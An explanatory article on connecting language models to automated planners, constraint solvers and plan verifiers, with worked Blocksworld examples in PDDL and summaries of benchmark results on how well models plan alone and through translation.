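# Language models with external planners, solvers and verifiers, and what a model's planning failures say about the whole system

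## What are planners, solvers and verifiers, and why connect a language model to them?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that turns one situation into another. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, trace it to the 1960s and to Shakey, an early mobile robot. The field has since produced planners, general-purpose programs that can work out the steps for a task nobody has posed before, but somebody must first write the task in a formal language. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take a task in ordinary English and will write a plan for nearly anything, but nothing in how they work guarantees that the plan succeeds.

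In the early 2020s researchers began to connect language models to planners, solvers and verifiers. A bare model is a language model that answers without tools or outside feedback, however much reasoning it writes out. A scaffolded system is a model together with the programs, tools and feedback loops around it. In direct planning, the model writes the sequence of actions itself. Much of the dispute about whether language models "can plan" concerns direct planning by bare models.

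### A planning task and its formal description

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small puzzle from Blocksworld, a toy domain that planning researchers have long used for tests. Five blocks are stacked in one tower on a table, in the order b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom. A robot arm moves one block at a time, and a block can have at most one other block directly on it. The goal is to put b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1.

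Every planning task has objects, a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Liu and colleagues write the task as a tuple ⟨S, s_init, S_G, A, f⟩. S is the finite set of possible states, s_init the starting state, S_G the set of states that satisfy the goal and A the set of actions. The function f maps a state and an action to the next state. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_N that leads from s_init to a state in S_G, where each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it.

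This is classical planning, the simplest kind. It assumes that the starting state is known, that every action has exactly one outcome and takes no time, and that nothing about the world is hidden. Relaxing these assumptions gives harder variants, such as planning with uncertain outcomes or with actions that take time.

Nobody writes out S state by state, because it grows too fast. Five blocks can stand on a table in 501 different arrangements of towers, and ten blocks in about 59 million. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and others created in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition, avoids the problem by describing a state as a list of true statements, such as `(on b5 b3)` or `(clear b5)`, and an action as a rule for changing the list. This is the action of putting one block on another, adapted from the domain file *4 Op-blocks world* with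 more readable names:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?under))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?under) (clear ?top) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?top)) (not (clear ?under))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for objects. The arm must be holding the block that goes on top, and the block underneath must be clear, meaning nothing is on it. Afterwards the arm is empty and the block underneath is no longer clear. That last effect, `(not (clear ?under))`, is the only rule against putting two blocks on the same block.

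A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file defines which kinds of statement exist and what each action requires and changes. Blocksworld has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it and unstacking it. The problem file gives the objects, starting state and goal for one case. The same domain file can be used with any number of problem files.

*PDDL and the Blocks World*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives a small, complete example. Three blocks are stacked with C on B and B on A, and the goal is to reverse the order. The problem file asks only for A on B and B on C. It doesn't need to say that C must end up on the table, because the domain's rules allow no other place for it. From the problem file and the domain file, the planner produces six actions: unstack C, put it down, unstack B, stack it on C, pick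 up A, and stack it on B.

### GPT-4 and the five blocks

Liu and colleagues gave the five-block problem to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in plain English and without tools. The prompt stated the rule about one block per block. GPT-4 answered with six moves:

| Step | GPT-4's move | Towers afterwards, top block first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | b5-b3-b4-b2-b1 |
| 1 | b5 to the table | b3-b4-b2-b1, b5 |
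| 2 | b3 onto b5 | b4-b2-b1, b3-b5 |
| 3 | b4 to the table | b2-b1, b3-b5, b4 |
| 4 | b2 onto b5 | impossible: b3 is already on b5 |
| 5 | b1 onto b2 | never reached |
| 6 | b4 onto b1 | never reached |

The first three moves are valid, and step 2 achieves part of the goal. Each move corresponds to two PDDL actions, lifting a block and setting it down. At step 4 the arm can lift b2 off b1, but it can't stack b2 on b5. Stacking requires `(clear b5)`, which became false at step 2 when the arm put b3 on b5.

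The rest of the plan would have worked if b2 had been on the table at step 4. Every step of a plan has to be possible, and the plan has to reach the goal. Someone who updated the list of statements after each move without checking preconditions would miss this mistake, because the final list has b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1, as the goal requires.

Liu and colleagues found that most of GPT-4's plans in their experiments were infeasible, and they attributed this mainly to a failure to reason about preconditions. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 could not keep track of which block was on which and which were clear. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covers four newer models on tasks that need 2 to 30 actions, and their plans still failed most often by ignoring preconditions.

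### Planners, constraint solvers and verifiers

A classical planner takes in a domain file and a problem file and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The most popular method, according to Katz and colleagues, is heuristic search. The program starts from the initial state, finds the states that the available actions lead to, estimates how far each is from the goal, and continues from the promising ones. It derives the estimates automatically from the task description, so nobody has to supply hints about blocks. The names don't matter either, so the planner would solve the task just as well if someone replaced `stack` and `clear` with random strings throughout both files.

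Some planners return any valid plan, while others guarantee an optimal one, such as the shortest, which can be much harder. In Blocksworld, an easy way to find a valid plan is to put every block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. For planning in general, finding even one valid plan is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as difficult. A planner can therefore run out of time or memory on a task that has a solution.

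A constraint solver takes a set of unknowns and conditions on them, and returns values that satisfy every condition or reports that none exist. Z3, a widely used solver, handles conditions that mix logic with arithmetic, such as "if the traveller flies on Friday, the hotel and the flight together must cost under 500 dollars". To choose between a planner and a constraint solver, Katz and colleagues suggest asking whether the order of decisions matters. It doesn't in a Sudoku, so a constraint solver suits that puzzle better. Choosing flights and hotels within a budget is often closer to a Sudoku than to stacking blocks, where order matters. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems in which a language model turns a request into input for a constraint solver.

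Planners and solvers overlap. One planning method from the 1990s fixes a number of steps, rewrites the task as one large logical formula, and gives the formula to a solver. If the solver finds no solution, the method increases the number of steps and tries again.

A verifier has the easier job of checking a proposed plan against the domain file and the problem file. VAL, the standard verifier for PDDL, began as a tool for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competitors (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004, *VAL*). It accepts a plan as valid if every step is executable and the final state satisfies the goal. Given GPT-4's six moves in PDDL form, a verifier of this kind would stop at step 4 and report that b5 is not clear.

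Checking a plan takes one pass through it, while finding one may take a search through millions of states. This difference makes it attractive to have an unreliable program propose plans and a reliable one check them. The advantage disappears if the verifier must check that a plan is the best possible, because it would then have to rule out every better plan. Howey and colleagues also had VAL suggest repairs for flawed plans, in a space operations project where people proposed the plans. Much later, researchers had language models propose them instead.

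### What "sound" and "complete" promise

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. A program that never returned a plan would be sound but incomplete, and the original STRIPS planning algorithm of 1971 was sound but missed some solutions. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. Most modern classical planners are both sound and complete in theory, but completeness assumes enough time and memory, and experimenters set limits. Liu and colleagues allowed their planner 200 seconds per task. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, allowed theirs 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

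Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model on its own offers neither guarantee, so they ran every model-generated plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

Both guarantees hold only relative to the formal description supplied. Suppose the author of the domain file forgets `(not (clear ?under))` in the `stack` action. Then b5 still counts as clear after b3 has been placed on it. Steps 4, 5 and 6 of GPT-4's plan become legal, so a sound verifier will accept the whole plan, and a sound planner could return it. No physical arm could follow the plan, even though both programs worked correctly. If the problem file instead omits one fact about the starting state, a complete planner may correctly find that the task, as described, has no solution. Cao and colleagues note that even minor modelling errors can make planning fail completely.

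A smaller worry is that the programs themselves may be wrong. Howey and colleagues remark that a proof of soundness depends on how its writers interpret PDDL, and software also has bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found tasks on which VAL accepted incorrect plans, and others on which it crashed when given correct ones. They wrote a new verifier with a machine-checked proof that it follows their stated definition of PDDL. This addresses bugs in the checker but not errors in a domain file's description of the world, which seem more likely than checker bugs once a language model is writing the files.

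### Three ways to connect a language model

Liu and colleagues compare planning to arithmetic. A language model doesn't need to be trained on every possible sum because calculators exist, and planners exist too. But planners are hard to use, since translating an ordinary request into PDDL takes experts a long time. Language models can help because they are good at rewriting text from one form into another and have a lot of informal knowledge about how things work. By 2026, the case for combining the two rests less on ability, since Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models without external tools had caught up with good planners on a demanding set of tasks. Guarantees and lower computing needs still favour a combination. A classical planner often needs only seconds on a single processor core, while a large model needs a cluster of specialised chips.

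In the translate-then-solve design, the model writes a formal description of the task and a separate planner or constraint solver finds the plan. In the propose-and-verify design, the model writes whole plans and a verifier rejects the bad ones, usually with a reason, until one passes or the attempts run out. In the third design, the model writes code that produces the plan, such as a short Blocksworld program that puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks.

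Researchers disagree about which of these makes the best use of a model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models cannot plan by themselves, but they also object to using them only as "glorified translators". A translator, they argue, inherits all the limits of the planner behind it, including what its formal language can express, whereas a model that proposes candidate plans is constrained only by the checkers. Proposing plans this way gives up completeness, because a sound verifier rejects bad plans but can accept a good one only if the model proposes it. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) covers the translating role and lists ambiguity in the original request among its open difficulties.

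In each design the model does something other than direct planning, so its failure to plan alone doesn't settle whether the system will fail. GPT-4 lost track of which block was covered, but it can't make that mistake in a system that leaves the search to a planner, because the planner tracks the blocks mechanically. However, a model that loses track of a block while planning might also lose track of a fact while writing the problem file, or propose one impossible plan after another until the budget runs out. Whether the model's failures carry over in this way depends on how much the skill of describing a task has in common with the skill of solving it, which has to be tested by experiment. The answer affects how to interpret a test of a bare model, since anyone with access to the model can attach a planner to it afterwards.

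## How well do language models plan without outside help?

Much of the early evidence that language models plan badly comes from PlanBench, a set of test tasks that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues modelled on the International Planning Competition. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PlanBench, reported how six models had done on 600 of its Blocksworld tasks, worded in plain English. GPT-4 (2023) wrote a valid plan for 35% of them, and GPT-4o (2024) did about the same. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) did best, at 59%. The tasks were small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of no more than 16 steps, as Corrêa and colleagues point out.

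### Disguised blocks

PlanBench also includes an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the ordinary names with misleading ones. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and one block being on another becomes one object "craving" another. The prompt still includes the exact requirements and effects of each action. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 tasks with the ordinary names and none with the misleading ones, while GPT-4 fell from 210 to one. Adding a worked example to the prompt helped a little, but the best result was GPT-4's 26 out of 600.

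A classical planner does equally well on both versions, as would any program that worked out its plans from the stated preconditions and effects. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were more likely retrieving something close to plans from their training data, which contains plenty of text about stacking blocks and very little about objects that crave each other. They also had a theoretical reason to expect this, arguing that a language model can't do principled reasoning on its own because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, however hard the question is.

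The researchers thought that people who credited the models with planning had confused knowing what goes into a plan, which models are good at, with putting the steps in an order where none spoils a later one. Someone who asks for a wedding plan, with no intention of carrying it out step by step, won't notice the difference. When the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with each other, the models did better.

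A model that fails when names are obfuscated was not necessarily recalling memorised plans, because names carry information that a competent planner may legitimately use. A person who hears about blocks knows at once that the bottom of a tower has to go down first, and would be much slower with objects that "crave" each other, but that wouldn't show the person had memorised plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* keeps its action names meaningful for a related reason, which is that obfuscating them would test symbol manipulation, while most claims about models concern planning in natural language. Still, Claude 3 Opus's fall from 356 tasks to zero is too steep to be explained by slowness alone, so the model must have depended heavily on the words.

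Later models overcame much of this weakness because developers trained them to write out long working before they answer. These reasoning models use more computation on harder tasks, which greatly weakens the argument from fixed computation per token. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), they did better than ordinary models on both plain and disguised Blocksworld. QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for each disguised task it solved, far more than for plain ones.

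### The competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues released their first results in November 2025, in which GPT-5 performed about as well as LAMA, a classical planner that researchers often use as a baseline. They later added newer Gemini models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run past 1,000 steps. Each model received the domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The researchers also ran DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, planners that had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

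| Model or planner | Date of model | Solved, of 360 | Solved when obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | | 234 | 234 |

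GPT-5 came out only four months after GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump in performance probably comes from GPT-5's training for reasoning, so the kind of model matters here as much as its release date. The 2024 models solved almost no tasks once they were obfuscated. With obfuscation, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu amounts to 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, and a second run could plausibly reverse it. The results for single domains differ much more:

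| Domain | What the plan must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
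| Sokoban | Push boxes onto goal squares | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 30 | 34 | 33 |

The model's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Once a model has worked out the steps for making one sandwich, it can repeat them for 200 children. The model is weakest in Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34, and in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. It also failed nine Miconic tasks, although all three planners solved every task in that domain. Running all three planners on every task would solve at least 253 of the 360, more than any of the models solved.

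Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the obfuscation, using only their structure, such as a grid on which something pushes something else. It never identified the other four domains. With obfuscation it lost seven tasks in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the unrecognised ones. If its obfuscated score depended on remembering the domains, it should have lost more tasks in the unrecognised group. This is good evidence that recall is not the main explanation for the score, although recognition may have prevented a larger loss in the recognised domains, which are harder to begin with.

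Somebody had already written the PDDL for all of these tasks, so the scores measure how well a model can search for a plan given a correct formal description. They don't measure how well it handles a vague request in English.

### Sliding puzzles

GPT-5 did far worse on a children's puzzle. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 instances of the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty square. The shortest solution is never more than 31 moves long, and an ordinary search program finds it almost instantly. The models had no tools, and each response could take up to 30 minutes and 64,000 tokens. GPT-5-Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, solved 30% of the puzzles with its best prompt, which demonstrated a simple search procedure, and 22% with a prompt that showed ordinary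 step-by-step working. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and its usual mistake was to slide a tile that wasn't next to the empty square, the same kind of error as GPT-4's move onto a covered block.

GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% with outside help. After a failure, Schepanowski and Ling returned the model to its last valid position, described the mistake, gave the length of the shortest solution from there, and allowed up to three more attempts. The successful solutions averaged 49 moves, though 21 would have been enough.

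In another test, Schepanowski and Ling asked models to choose one move at a time from a list of valid moves. No model solved a single puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier position. They take this as a sign of weak planning even when a model doesn't have to keep track of the rules. But each request included only the current board, the valid moves and the model's previous move. Without its earlier plan in the prompt, a model may start a different one at every turn and return to an earlier position without detecting it, so it is hard to tell whether the failures came from weak planning or a lack of memory.

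The same model wrote a valid 1,729-step plan in Miconic, a domain about moving lift passengers, but failed a sliding puzzle that needs 21 steps. The passengers hardly interfere with each other, so a planner can deal with them one at a time, whereas moving one tile into place tends to push others out. Plan length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a claim that models fail "beyond N steps" means little unless it names the domain.

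*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested much newer models than the sliding-puzzle study from a year earlier, with which it shares an author. The models had to give a shortest complete plan in a single response, without tools. The boards were 4-by-4, some with one to three blocked squares. The main set has 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and a harder set has 80 boards whose shortest solutions take 50 or 60 moves. Each model tried every board three times.

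| Model | Reached the goal, 10–40 moves | Found a shortest plan | Average extra moves | Reached the goal, 50–60 moves | Average extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8 | 100% | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13 | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28 | 64.2% | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 31 | 67.1% | 189 |
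| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19 | 10.0% | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 20 | 11.7% | 145 |

The figures for extra moves include only plans that reached the goal, which makes Luna and Haiku look better because their successes were more often on the shorter puzzles. To avoid rewarding models for failing, Cheng and Ling calculate a combined score, R × Q × E. R is the share of plans in which every move is legal, Q is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal, and E is the average, over the successful plans, of the shortest possible length divided by the actual length. For GPT-5.6 Sol this gives 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558, or about 0.47. Astra scores 0.83 and Haiku 0.34.

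Only 16 of Sol's 158 failed plans contained an illegal move. The other 142 were legal but did not end at the goal. Even the weaker models in this group mostly keep track of the board, which the models of 2025 often could not do.

Cheng and Ling chose boards on which some shortest solution never moves a tile away from its destination. This let them prove the shortest length without running a search, but it probably made the puzzles easier than random ones, which often require moving a tile the wrong way first. The perfect scores may not carry over to random boards.

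### Very long plans and shortest plans

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked for the size at which Gemini 3 Pro fails in Blocksworld, and measured how close its plans came to the shortest. In most of their tasks no tower contains more than one of the blocks that the goal mentions, which makes the shortest plan easy to calculate. Every block on top of a needed block has to go to the table, at a cost of two actions. Every needed block except the lowest then takes two more actions to put in place. If T is the set of needed blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, the shortest plan has this length:

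C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1), summed over the blocks b in T

In the smallest task of one series, the goal is to put block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks are stacked on b3 and three on b16. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan, which has 22 actions, two to clear away each of these ten blocks and two to move b3.

That series makes the towers taller and more numerous while adding needed blocks. The model found a shortest plan for each of the first 15 tasks, the longest of which takes 422 steps. It failed at 502 steps, succeeded at 536, and failed on all 16 larger tasks. In a series with a single needed block under ever taller towers, the first failure came at 301 steps and the last success at 619. With many towers that each held one needed block, it produced a valid plan for only 14 of 43 tasks, according to the detailed results. (The main text gives a success rate of about 58%.)

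The limit around 500 steps isn't rigid. The researchers also rewrote the tasks as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks. Gemini 3 Pro then failed on some easy tasks, including the 22-step one, but found the shortest possible plan for the largest, which took 1,284 steps.

Bohnet and colleagues stress that the model found shortest plans where classical planners found nothing, but they stopped the planners after 60 seconds, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The obvious method for these tasks, clearing the needed blocks and then stacking them, also always gives a shortest plan, so a few lines of code could produce it. A harder series puts two needed blocks in each tower, which makes the plan's length depend on the order in which they are dug out. Gemini 3 Pro found a shortest plan for 5 of those 50 tasks, and most of its other valid plans were 25 to 35% too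 long. Cheng and Ling's results are consistent with this pattern, in which a model reaches the goal by a workable method but uses extra moves wherever that method isn't the best one.

The failures on the largest tasks seem to come more from running out of room to reason than from bad strategy. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, and its failures were concentrated where its reasoning was longest. For one task that needed 1,614 steps, it returned a plan with 16. A 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle concerned a similar question about whether a model fails at planning or only at writing everything out.

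Small errors also add up over a long plan. If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a plan of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An error rate of 1% gives a 78% chance of success at 25 steps and 37% at 100. To get half of its 1,000-step plans right, a model needs an error rate of about 0.07%. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B on the simplest possible Sokoban levels, in which the player pushes one box down a straight corridor. Accuracy fell consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they offer accumulated errors as a possible explanation. But these levels involve no real choices, and the only difficulty is counting the identical squares in the corridor. A model that writes "right" 41 times instead of 40 has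 miscounted, which tells us little about how well it chooses between actions.

### Which deficits remain

The best models of 2026 have overcome the weakness that PlanBench exposed. They solve small tasks, and disguising the names lowers their performance only slightly. They are also much more reliable, though still not guaranteed to succeed. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each completed all 1,200 of their sliding-puzzle attempts, but a model that fails about once in every thousand attempts could easily have done the same. Cheaper models from the same companies still fail often. Sliding puzzles of 60 moves are also too short to show whether newer models can get past the limit that Gemini 3 Pro reached at around 500 steps.

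Recognising that a task has no solution is a separate skill, and the evidence on it comes from older models. *Testing the Planning Claims* appeared in October 2026, but it tests GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of which is a reasoning model. They recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, and in nearly all the others they gave a plan that couldn't work. The same paper cites a recognition rate of 27% on impossible Blocksworld tasks for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (2024).

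Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible reason. They gave small open models (up to 27 billion parameters) 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process and analysed the answers with statistical methods from educational testing. The simplest statistical model that fit the answers well had two abilities, and strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. The first is judging which actions are possible now and what they change. The second is judging which situations can ever come about and what any successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. A model weak in the second would have trouble seeing that a goal is out of reach. It is unknown whether these findings hold for the largest models.

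Results also depend on how the task is presented. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested planning from pictures, with games such as rotating pipes until they all connect or untangling ropes. The model sees a new picture after every action, which makes this slightly easier than writing a whole plan without feedback. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50% of the episodes on average and in 21% of the rope games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best classical planners on PDDL, managed 4%. Some of these failures may come from misreading the picture, but a robot that misreads a scene will still carry out a bad plan.

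Language models have improved least in the memory, energy and time they need to plan. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory, while each planner had 8 GiB. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even where they solved as many tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more reasoning tokens when tasks were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. On the 8-puzzle, GPT-5-Thinking with feedback took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solution.

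## What happens when a model translates the task and a planner solves it?

Liu and colleagues built LLM+P, a 2023 system that became the template for later translate-then-solve work. They tested it on the five-block rearrangement problem that GPT-4 had failed to solve by itself.

### The five blocks again

Liu and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for a problem file and gave it only the English description. With the facts put in order from the top of the tower down, GPT-4's file contained:

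```
(:init (empty) (clear b5) (on b5 b3) (on b3 b4)
       (on b4 b2) (on b2 b1))
(:goal (and (on b4 b1) (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5)))
```

The goal is right, but the starting state has two mistakes. GPT-4 wrote `empty` where the domain file uses `arm-empty`, so a planner can't process the file. GPT-4 also left out the fact that b1 is on the table. PDDL treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so b1 would be on neither the table nor another block. The arm can only pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, so it couldn't move b1. With only the name corrected, a planner could process the file but would find that the task has no solution.

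Liu and colleagues then added one worked example to the prompt, a different five-block task together with its problem file. The example used `arm-empty` and stated which block was on the table, which covered both of GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4's next file worked without changes, and the planner returned twelve actions, two for each move:

| Move | Planner's actions | GPT-4's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack b5 from b3, put it down | Same |
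| 2 | Unstack b3 from b4, stack it on b5 | Same |
| 3 | Unstack b4 from b2, put it down | Same |
| 4 | Unstack b2 from b1, put it down | b2 onto b5 (impossible) |
| 5 | Pick up b1, stack it on b2 | Same |
| 6 | Pick up b4, stack it on b1 | Same |

The full test had 20 tasks in each of seven domains and used the version of GPT-4 available in September 2023. These are the numbers of tasks for which each method found any valid plan:

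| Domain | Direct planning, with an example | Translation, no example | Translation, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Storage | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Termes | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tyreworld | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Total of 140 | 24 | 0 | 97 |

The planner guaranteed the shortest plan for 64 of the 97 tasks. In Tyreworld, where a robot changes flat tyres, it did so for only two tasks before time ran out. Letting GPT-4 search for itself didn't help. In one version, GPT-4 proposed actions, rated the partial plans and extended the promising ones. It solved 5 of the 140 tasks, and usually ran out of time because the search needed so many calls to the model.

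In the middle column, GPT-4's prompt included neither an example nor the domain file, so it had to guess the names that the domain file used. One wrong guess makes a problem file useless, so the zeros there don't show that GPT-4 was unable to translate. Floortile is a clearer failure, because GPT-4 had an example and still wrote files that left the floor tiles disconnected, which made the tasks unsolvable. Faulty problem files also caused most of the failures elsewhere.

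In this experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that a human expert had already written the domain file, with every precondition and effect, so GPT-4 only had to fill in the objects, the starting state and the goal.

### When the model also writes the rules

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models write both files, supplying only the names and parameters of the actions. GPT-4o (2024) wrote files that a planner could solve for 64 of 100 Blocksworld tasks, and 60 of the resulting plans were correct. When GPT-4o planned directly, it solved 33 of the 100 tasks.

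The gap was wider when the researchers disguised the names, as in Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4o solved none of 100 disguised tasks directly and 70 through translation. If the prompt states that an object needs some property before an action can happen, the model can copy that condition into PDDL whatever the property is called, without knowing anything about blocks.

These descriptions were already close to PDDL, spelling out every precondition and effect in English. When Huang and Zhang reworded them the way a person might write them, every model they compared did worse. A natural description doesn't mention that the top block of a tower is clear, because any reader can infer it. The models often left such facts out, which made the files unsolvable or the plans wrong. On Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with twelve actions, all the models scored close to zero even with the fuller descriptions.

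Translation did not give two reasoning models the same advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) planned well directly, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) did better on the more complex tasks when it planned than when it translated. GPT-4o therefore gained so much from translation partly because it planned so badly.

Newer systems let the model test and correct its files. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) an English description of a domain, the names of its actions, and a description of one task. The model had to decide for itself which facts to track and what each action requires and changes. It worked in a loop of up to 50 rounds with several tools:

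- File tools create and edit the two PDDL files. The editing tool rejects any change that introduces a syntax error.
- A planner returns either a plan or a report on why it failed.
- A separate prompt asks the model to review the plan against the English description, without seeing the PDDL, and to look for steps that break a stated or implied rule.

A simulator then carried out the plan. The system could not consult this simulator while writing the files. The test had 106 tasks from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. One domain, Ring and Peg, was new, so the model was unlikely to have seen PDDL files for it. In the table, the "fixed order" version has the same tools but calls them in a set sequence, and NL2Plan is an older system that writes the files in fixed stages.

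| Method | Elevator (20) | Hanoi (20) | Ring and Peg (30) | Satellite (36) | All (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 18 | 15 | 28 | 34 | 95 (89.6%) |
| Direct planning | 18 | 12 | 29 | 20 | 79 (74.5%) |
| NL2Plan | 14 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 48 (45.3%) |
| PDDLCoder, no plan review | 18 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 73 (68.9%) |
| PDDLCoder, file tools only | 19 | 12 | 11 | 26 | 68 (64.2%) |
| PDDLCoder, fixed order | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 60 (56.6%) |

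PDDLCoder solved 16 more tasks than direct planning, and 14 of those were in Satellite. In Ring and Peg, direct planning did slightly better. Without the plan review, PDDLCoder solved fewer tasks than the same model planning directly, so its gain in this test depended on feedback about the plans. In Ring and Peg, the model often left out the rule against moving a ring that lies under another ring. The planner then produced plans that moved such rings, and the review flagged the error.

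PDDLCoder also used more computation. It wrote about 33,000 tokens per task and read 173,000, while direct planning wrote 7,400 and read 2,500. But the extra output alone doesn't explain the gain, because a direct planner that checked and revised its own plans wrote 22,800 tokens and solved only 74 tasks. Laule and colleagues ran each method once, so differences of a few tasks may be chance.

With weaker models, the system fell apart. This table shows how the 106 runs ended for six open models:

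| Model | No valid files | Valid files, no plan | Plan failed in simulator | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

GLM 4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout often failed to act on error messages and repeated the same invalid edit until they ran out of rounds. PDDLCoder still matched or beat every alternative, including planning directly, with all the models except Llama 4 Scout.

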